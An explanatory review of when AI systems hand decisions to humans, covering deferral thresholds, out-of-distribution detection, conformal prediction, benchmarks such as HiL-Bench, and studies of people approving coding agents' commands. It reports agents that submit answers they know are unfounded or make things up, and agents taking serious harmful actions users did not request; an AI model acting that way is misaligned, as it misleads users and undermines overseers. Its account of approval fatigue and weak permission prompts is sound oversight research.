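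Recalibration does little to fix this. Suppose developers scale down an overconfident system's confidence, so that 99% becomes 90% and 90% becomes 75%. The cases stay in the same order, so staff with time for one case in ten receive the same tenth as before. Recalibration does help when the cutoff is based on costs, because it changes how many cases the system passes on. It could have corrected the 78% estimate in the example above.

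Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this on images. A standard way of recalibrating, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, made confidence more accurate but barely changed the gap between the real and ideal systems. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Such networks tend to disagree about difficult images, so averaging lowers confidence especially on those images.

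### Asking a person who also makes mistakes

The threshold rule assumes that the human is always right. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, dropped this assumption and introduced learning to defer, which trains a system to account for the person who will receive its difficult cases. In their experiments, when both kinds of system passed on the same share of cases, those trained this way were more accurate than those that had only learned to withhold answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived a training objective that, given enough data, leads to the best division of cases between the model and a particular expert.

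*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) counts the cost of asking as a consultation fee plus the cost of the expert's own errors. If the human is wrong with probability h, asking costs c_l + h × c_w, and the threshold becomes

τ* = 1 − c_l/c_w − h

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the confidence threshold for acting without asking drops from 75% to 65% when the human is wrong 10% of the time instead of never. In the 68% case, asking now has an expected loss of 1.40, while acting still has an expected loss of 1.28, so the overconfident machine would have made the better choice by accident.

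The value of h also changes from case to case and from hour to hour. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that estimates the expert's current reliability from recent results. In tests with simulated experts, it made better decisions than systems that ignored time.

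A system that passes some cases to a person learns how accurate that person currently is only from those cases. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence of whether a lunch break has helped. Sending cases can also cause the fatigue, because each one adds to the workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore describes a system that models the expert's accuracy as a function of the work already done.

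People may also work differently when they know a machine has declined to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. The patients were short of breath and could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the researchers hid the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you".

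On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the difference. But when clinicians were told that the AI had deferred, they left conditions that patients had untreated more often than they did without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition when it deferred. Perhaps some still took a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may explain some of the change.

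The message people receive when an AI defers to them can also affect how well they do. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that, in an experiment with wildlife conservation data, people did significantly better when the researchers told them that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. A developer who estimates h from people working alone may therefore get the wrong figure for people who receive cases from a machine.

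### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence is least trustworthy on out-of-distribution inputs, so one safeguard is a detector that flags them and passes them to a human. Most detectors reuse the model. They flag an input if the model's confidence is low, or if the features it extracts are far from those of its training examples.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a model trained to tell cars from trucks learns only the features that separate the two, not those that distinguish a dog from both. If a dog happens to share some truck-like features, the model may confidently label it a truck. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a feature-based detector could pick out dogs. It scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Detectors based on confidence also wrongly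 flag familiar images as unfamiliar when the images are merely ambiguous.

Better methods might solve some of these problems, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. They call detection learnable if a method trained only on familiar inputs gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the number of examples grows, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later.

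The proof for the general case relies on overlap, where some inputs could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones are blurred in the same way, and the detector handles all the sharp images correctly. It must either accept or reject the blurred ones.

| Share of images that are unfamiliar | Errors if it accepts blurred images | Errors if it rejects them |
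|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |

The better rule depends on how common unfamiliar images are. The training data contain only familiar images, so they are the same in both rows and lead to the same rule, which must be poor in at least one row. More training data would not help, but knowing how common unfamiliar images will be would help. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if designers have this figure.

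Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that it is unlearnable when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the models have limited flexibility, as fully connected neural networks of a fixed size do. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but far too many for any training set to cover. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection can still be unlearnable with no limit on the models' flexibility, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many places where the unfamiliar inputs might be.

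Detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs are always at least some known distance from familiar ones. In that case, Garov and Chaudhuri's method amounts to accepting any input within that distance of a training example and rejecting the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the earlier paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They add that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

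A detector that measures how far an image is from a car's training images might flag a flooded motorway. It would probably not flag a stationary car seen from behind at night, because that looks much like ordinary traffic.

### A guarantee that depends on familiar conditions

Conformal prediction does not require trusting a model's confidence. It gives a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however good or bad the model is.

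The method starts with cases whose right answers are known, say 99 of them. For each, the developer uses the model to score how badly the right answer fits, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a new case, the list includes every answer that scores no higher than the 90th score. If the new case comes from the same source, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible places in the order, so the right answer has a 90% chance of being on the list.

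Conformal prediction can give a machine a list of possible answers, and the machine can act when the list has one answer and ask a human when it has several. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give error guarantees for systems that can decline to answer. A basic 90% guarantee means that the list includes the right answer in at least 90% of all cases on average, counting those the machine passes to a human. If the machine acts in 70 cases out of 100, all ten permitted misses could be among those 70, and only about 86% of its actions would be right.

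The calculation requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, so the new case could just as well have been one of the original 99. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of this assumption as "all too common". *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives examples such as a clinic that takes its images differently or has a different mix of diseases. Even without such changes, the guarantee does not apply to each disease separately.

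A larger share of hard cases can cause the same problem, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the original cases were easy, the list contained the right answer in 90% of them, as promised. If only half of the new cases are easy, the figure falls to 82.5%, and the machine's output does not show the change.

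*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data from around the Covid pandemic, found problems with methods for detecting and correcting for changed conditions. Two standard tests detected a change in every task but could not distinguish changes that broke the guarantee from harmless ones. A method that adjusts the lists as errors come in restored the average, but it made the lists longer and much less informative. A machine that escalates whenever it has more than one answer would then make many more requests.

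### What the proofs rule out

*HalluPrism* (2026) proves that any escalation rule based on a single score has a similar weakness, whether the score is a confidence, a second model's verdict or the output of conformal prediction. Unless the score captures everything that determines whether an answer is safe, some wrong answers will score above the cutoff. A deployment could consist almost entirely of such cases, in which case the machine would escalate almost nothing and nearly all of its answers would be wrong.

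These proofs rule out guarantees that hold under all conditions. They do not show that a given machine will do badly, because they allow for combinations of conditions that may never occur. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the theory predicts because the unfamiliar inputs in real data and standard tests tend to be well separated from the familiar ones. This is plausible, but it makes a good score on such a test weak evidence of how a detector will do on harder cases. When Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detection model on images from a different hospital system, its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

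A manufacturer can make the assumptions more realistic by limiting where the machine operates, which is the purpose of an operational design domain. The machine then has to detect when it is leaving the domain. A map is enough to check a limit such as the type of road. But if the limit is how well the cameras can see, the machine faces the problem of unfamiliar inputs again.

### One real alarm in 106

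Suppose that a detector works well in practice. It catches 95% of the cases where the machine needs help and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the others. If the machine needs help once in 10,000 decisions, then in a million decisions:

| | Decisions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Help needed | 100 | 95 |
| Help not needed | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. The detector is good, but the cases it looks for are so rare that false alarms on 1% of ordinary decisions far outnumber them. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 10,500 ordinary decisions.

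By the threshold rule, even these alarms may be worth answering. If the machine always errs when it needs help and never otherwise, its chance of being correct after an alarm is about 99.1%. Asking for help is better if an error is more than 106 times as bad as asking, as a motorway crash easily is. If an error is only four times as bad, the machine should ignore its detector.

At one decision a second, the person answering the alarms would get one about every 99 seconds and a real one about every three hours. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 105 times out of 106. The vigilance experiments suggest that people who learn how rare the real cases are demand more evidence before reporting one. Careful checkers would also miss some. Of every 100 cases that needed help, the detector would flag 95. If the checkers missed 30% of those, the same share that people missed in Wolfe's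 experiment with targets about this rare, they would catch about 67.

Designers can raise the detector's cutoff to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more real cases. Using the detector only where trouble is common can work better. If the machine needs help with one in 100 decisions at roadworks, almost half of the same detector's alarms there will be real.

Requiring a second detector to agree before the alarm sounds would also help. If the second detector were equally good and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the pair would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999. But models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice. A second detector that used different information, such as a map or another kind of sensor, would help more.

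## Tests of whether AI models know when to hand over

The proofs show that no detector can be reliable under all conditions, but they don't show how well real detectors work. Benchmarks measure this by counting how often a model flags a problem when it should and when it shouldn't. A perception model usually flags a problem by scoring how strange or doubtful its input is. A language model can ask a question, and newer tests check whether it asks the right one.

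### Strange objects on the road

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that classifiers' confidence became less trustworthy as test data moved further from the training data. More recent tests use the kind of input that should trigger a handover. For example, *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could use lidar to pick out objects that do not belong on a road. Lidar is a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and returns a cloud of points.

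Most of the scenes were staged. Two spotters watched for traffic on a quiet road while a third person put down an object, such as a chair or a computer monitor, and a fourth drove the scanning car past it. The team chose objects that were not in the software's training data.

The first detectors did badly. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of the points on strange objects, they also flagged 58% to 100% of the ordinary points. In one scene, the software labelled with high certainty a chair on the road as a vehicle.

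Detectors have improved quickly since then. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, combined two methods. One looks for points that fit no known category. The other learns to reconstruct normal scenes and flags whatever it reconstructs badly, which catches some objects that the first method misses. Their comparison on the 19 STU scenes set aside for validation includes these results:

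| Detector | Ordinary points wrongly flagged | Strange objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks combined (2025) | 37.34% | 18% |
| LIDO (2026) | 34.86% | 32% |
| NDP (2026) | 1.43% | 51% |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | 0.08% | 66% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, a detector would wrongly flag more points than it correctly flags, because strange objects make up very little of a scene. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), the validation scenes contain about 194 million points in 1,960 scans, and only 87,499 of those points lie on strange objects. An average scan therefore has about 45 such points out of 99,000. At 0.08%, a detector would wrongly flag about 80 points per scan while catching about 42 real ones. At 37%, it would wrongly flag nearly 37,000.

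Grouping neighbouring points into objects removes many stray points. The system by Jiang and colleagues outlined 1,531 strange objects well enough to count as found and missed about 800. These totals count an object again in each scan where it appears. The system also reported 331 objects that did not match a real one closely enough. A car scans the road many times a second, so it may find an object that it missed in the previous scan, but it could miss an object that resembles normal scenery every time. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

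The validation scores may also be too high, because developers can study those scenes while they build a detector. NDP, the detector that Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) presented in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had an average precision of 74% on the validation scenes and 61% on the hidden test scenes. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks strange points above ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues reported only validation scores.

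The STU scenes are also all in clear daytime weather. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) adds recordings at night and in rain and snow, with ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes on or beside roads. LIDO, the best detector tested, wrongly flagged 32.66% of ordinary points, about the same as on STU. Several others flagged nearly all of them. Adding cameras helped the software recognise familiar things in familiar places, but did not consistently help with strange objects. Yan and colleagues did not test the detectors that now lead on STU, so it is unclear whether those detectors' gains carry over to darkness or bad weather.

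### Unfamiliar medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images among tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. The hardest to detect were similar to the training data but different enough to make the model's answer unreliable, such as images of a cancer type it had not seen. The simplest method, which uses only the model's confidence, accepted an average of 92% of these images when its cutoff was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

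A classifier trained on video of gallbladder operations had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled a familiar instrument a "grasper". When it gave the same label to robotic instruments it had never seen, from operations on pigs, its average confidence was 94%. The unfamiliar tools resembled a grasper more than anything else the classifier had learned, so a rule that escalated low-confidence cases would not have escalated these.

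The best method had an error rate of 12%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. The method compares an image with the training data at every stage of the network's processing, including the early stages that respond to edges and colours, so it is very good at detecting a change of scanner. It did much worse on images of a different cancer type taken with the same scanner at the same institution. A hospital using it might get many alerts after buying a new scanner and few when an unfamiliar disease appeared.

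Newer models have not solved this. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) applied models trained on both medical images and text to the same tissue slides. On a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing, its best results were 97.4% for images from a different field of medicine and 54.6% for the similar images.

### Finding a model's own mistakes

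A model can also fail on a familiar kind of image. Much of the medical research on this concerns segmentation, in which software outlines an organ or a tumour. *Context Matters* (2026) trained a classifier to predict which outlines were bad. The classifier scored between 0.69 and 0.80 on four sets of images, where guessing would score 0.5.

A score in that range can still be useful if failures are common. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and flagged scans where the combined result was uncertain. Out of 100 scans, a clinician would have to check about 35 and find about 15 real failures. That is a much higher share of real alarms than one in 106, but whether flagging saves time depends on how long each check takes compared with drawing the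 outline by hand.

Some published scores overstate how well detectors spot failures. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) points out that researchers often pool scans from several hospitals into one ranking. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 scans from one hospital and 50 of 100 from another. A detector that only recognised which hospital a scan came from would score 0.74 on the pooled scans, even though it could not tell a good outline from a bad one within either hospital.

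The software can also fail by missing an organ entirely, which leaves no outline whose uncertainty a detector could measure. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) excluded these cases from its detection scores and reported them separately as undetectable failures. A study that excluded them without reporting them would make its detector look safer than it was.

### How readily language models escalate

The threshold rule requires a system to estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models do each of these. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and two each from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, Meta's Llama family and the French company Mistral. Much stronger models have come out since.

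The main tasks used records of what people had decided or done. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose between acting on it and escalating the case to a human. In most runs, the prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

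The researchers then fitted a line showing how each model's rate of escalation changed with the accuracy in the hint. They used it to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they called its implicit threshold. The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right.

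The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with asking, which these prompts did not specify, so a low threshold isn't necessarily wrong. By the threshold rule, GPT-5-mini's 53% would be right if an error were about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano's 91% if it were about 11 times as bad. A company that switched between the two to save money would also change how cautious its system was, probably without noticing. Model size did not predict caution, since the larger model was the more cautious of the two Qwen models but the less cautious of the two GPT-5 models.

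The researchers estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the hint and finding which hinted accuracy had produced the same rate of escalation. This estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. Average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while real accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Individual estimates are rough because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates did not fall smoothly as the hinted accuracy rose. Overconfidence also did not always lead to recklessness, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate but was among the models most inclined to escalate.

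### Instructions and training

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
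|---|---|---|
| Hint about accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the cost information made little difference until the model had room to reason about it. Adding "ask if unsure, because mistakes are expensive" to a prompt may therefore help very little.

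Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and escalating if the result was above 1. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which they had left out of training.

Without the hint, the average fell to about 84%, and even that overstates the model's ability. The model still did the same arithmetic but made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. If an error is 50 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to the right decision. At a ratio of four to one, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the threshold rule to a number it was given, but not to estimate that number, which is the harder part of knowing when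 to hand over.

### Tasks with missing information

Researchers can use logs of AI agents at work to count how often the agents stop to ask, but they can't easily tell when the agents should have asked and didn't, because nobody has listed what information was missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, made such a list by removing information themselves, creating three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks. Half of the tasks were in software engineering and half required a database query.

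Some gaps were facts missing from the task. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Others were ambiguities or contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that named schools in the south. The agent could question a simulated human, which was a second AI model with a list of the gaps and their answers. The second model gave the answer if the question was about a gap on the list, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

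The benchmark scores an agent's questions on precision, the share that are about a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that they resolve. Suppose a task has four gaps and an agent asks five questions, of which two are irrelevant, two are about the same gap and one is about another gap. Precision is 60%, because three of the five questions are relevant, and recall is 50%, because two of the four gaps are resolved. Ask-F1 combines the two scores as their harmonic mean, here 55%. An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of under 15%.

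The agent in the example would still fail, because the team designed each task so that an agent must resolve every gap to pass. The main results compare four models' pass rates when they had all the information and when they had to ask for it, with three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
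| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% |
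| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% |

The models could do most of the work, so the low pass rates come mainly from questions they did not ask. Part of the drop comes from the rule that one missed gap fails the whole task. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts and have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on database tasks. Recall of 61% is therefore not as bad as the pass rate suggests, though the agent still guessed at more than a third of what it needed to know.

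When the team gave Claude the database tasks without letting it explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Reading the instructions more carefully would not have been enough, because most gaps became apparent only during the work, when the agent had already begun to settle on an interpretation.

The team used an AI model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly carried on with a wrong assumption. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Claude more often noted in its written reasoning that a task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway. On database tasks where it could not ask for help, this accounted for 45% of the failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, though there were only 20 such failures. Better detection would not help an agent that already notices the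 problem but fails to hand over.

A longer table in the same paper includes newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15%. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39%, no better than its predecessor, and GPT-5.5 passed 27%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, and the jump between the two GPT models shows how fast such scores can go out of date.

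### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. During training, the model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it earned up to one more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found.

Afterwards the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and passed more tasks it had not seen in training. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This is better evidence that training can improve a model's judgment than the fine-tuned Qwen3.5 results, because nobody told this model how likely it was to be wrong. But the test had only 30 tasks in each field, so one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

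The reward also sets how useless questions are weighed against missed gaps. In a task with four gaps, a question that resolves a new gap earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, while a useless one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above about 15%. That threshold suits a simulated human who never tires of questions. A company whose engineers had to answer them might want a larger penalty, but the model would then probably miss more gaps.

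### Simulated humans and absent clocks

Both language-model tests treat the human's answer as always correct. HiL-Bench returns the stored answer, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct prediction as whatever the person in the records decided. In practice, a loan officer may have made a bad decision, and a colleague may guess when asked a vague question. Neither test measures whether a model allows for such mistakes when it decides whether to ask.

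The simulated human in HiL-Bench also answers at once, so the benchmark does not test how an agent handles a delayed reply. In real use, an agent might ask a question at midnight and get no answer until nine the next morning. It would have to choose between waiting, working on something else, and making an assumption that it could undo later.

Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so the benchmark never includes a task that needs no questions. Many real requests are clear enough to carry out as written. An agent trained on HiL-Bench tasks might learn to assume that something is always missing and pester its users, and the benchmark would not detect this. Adding complete tasks would show how often an agent asks questions when it doesn't need to.

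The driving tests leave out time in a different way. STU's scores count only objects within 50 metres of the car. At 120 km/h a car covers that distance in 1.5 seconds, and drivers in the pooled studies took an average of 2.72 seconds to begin responding. Even at 50 km/h, the fastest the team drove while recording, a driver would have less than a second left to act. A detector with a perfect score at this range could trigger the brakes, but there would usually be too little time to hand over to the driver.

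## Logs and an experiment on people supervising coding agents

The simulated human in HiL-Bench answered every relevant question immediately. Real users have other work to do, and some stop reading what the agent shows them. The largest body of evidence on their behaviour comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

### Prompts, questions and interruptions

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, edits one, and then needs to run a shell command, a typed instruction that can do anything from starting a test to wiping a disk. It stops and shows a permission prompt, and the programmer approves or rejects the command. The agent may also stop to ask a question if the request was ambiguous. The programmer can interrupt at any time to redirect the agent or take over the work.

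The user can also turn the prompts off, so that the agent runs its commands without asking. The user then monitors the agent instead of approving its commands. Usually there is little to watch. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

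### What the February logs recorded

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concluded that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

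The other possibility is that they check less. The interruption rate covers all sessions together, so it doesn't show what people did when the prompts were off. Suppose that 40% of experienced users' turns ran on auto-approval and that nobody interrupted any of them. Users would then have to interrupt 15% of the remaining turns to produce the 9% average. The same calculation for new users gives about 6%. It is unlikely that nobody interrupted an auto-approved turn, but that is consistent with the published figures. So is the opposite, that people who auto-approve interrupt most.

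Interruptions can also increase without anyone watching more closely. Users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt to stop a bad command, because they can't reject it at a prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

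Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warned that it might ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. The logs don't show the questions it failed to ask. Claude most often stopped by itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

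An independent collection of logs, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), gives less favourable results. It contains almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, that open-source developers agreed to publish. The paper reports that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification" and that users interrupted in 4.5% of turns. The two teams may disagree partly because they counted different things as questions. The developers in *SWE-chat* are also early adopters, who may not work as most users do.

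### Checking the results but not the actions

In another 45.7% of turns, the developers in SWE-chat pushed back after the agent had replied, usually by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. Much of their supervision therefore came after the agent had acted.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both kinds of checking. In support of Anthropic's reading, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who read code carefully were not clearly more careful with permission prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

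Wu and colleagues found no reliable link between how much autonomy users gave their agents and how much they relied on safeguards other than approval, in any of 110 comparisons covering 11 kinds of work and ten safeguards. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve the remaining requests with less scrutiny. Among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

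Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed practitioners who had seen permission requests. About 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 48% said they read requests carefully, but 34% admitted they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and few people exaggerate their carelessness, so the 34% may be too low. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

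The surveys and logs are easiest to reconcile if experienced users keep checking what the agent produces but pay less attention to what it does along the way. Checking the output can catch mistakes that show up in the code, but a command that copies a password to an outside server or deletes a backup may leave no trace in the code.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests may be harmless. Anthropic pointed out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some things. But users have more reason to disagree with a plan for how to do a job than with a request to run a routine test.

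Approval prompts can also be hard to judge even for an alert reader, as several reviews have noted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had auto-approval on, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

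### One dangerous command per tester

To test whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

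Each of the 1,053 people saw one dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's users reject, so by then the danger made little difference to testers' decisions. This pattern resembles the vigilance decrement and the 1996 experiment in which people missed a single automation failure more often when it came late.

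The fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Anthropic did not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts first may have been those who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic also did not report how often testers blocked harmless commands. Without that number, we cannot use signal detection theory to distinguish testers who failed to recognise the danger from those who noticed something odd and let it pass.

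Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the study in an article announcing that the automated check would replace prompts as the default for most individual and team users. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the disk, which probably made them less careful than a programmer with a year's work on the machine. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

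The experiment measured approvals, not harm. In ordinary use, some dangerous commands would fail, and backups would undo the damage from others. Anthropic came closer to measuring harm by having a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is not the rate in everyday use, because flagged sessions are not typical, and it doesn't show how much harm the approval prompts prevented.

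### People who did better

In a smaller experiment, people were much better at stopping unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action separately let through 96 of 238 such actions and blocked the rest, about 60%.

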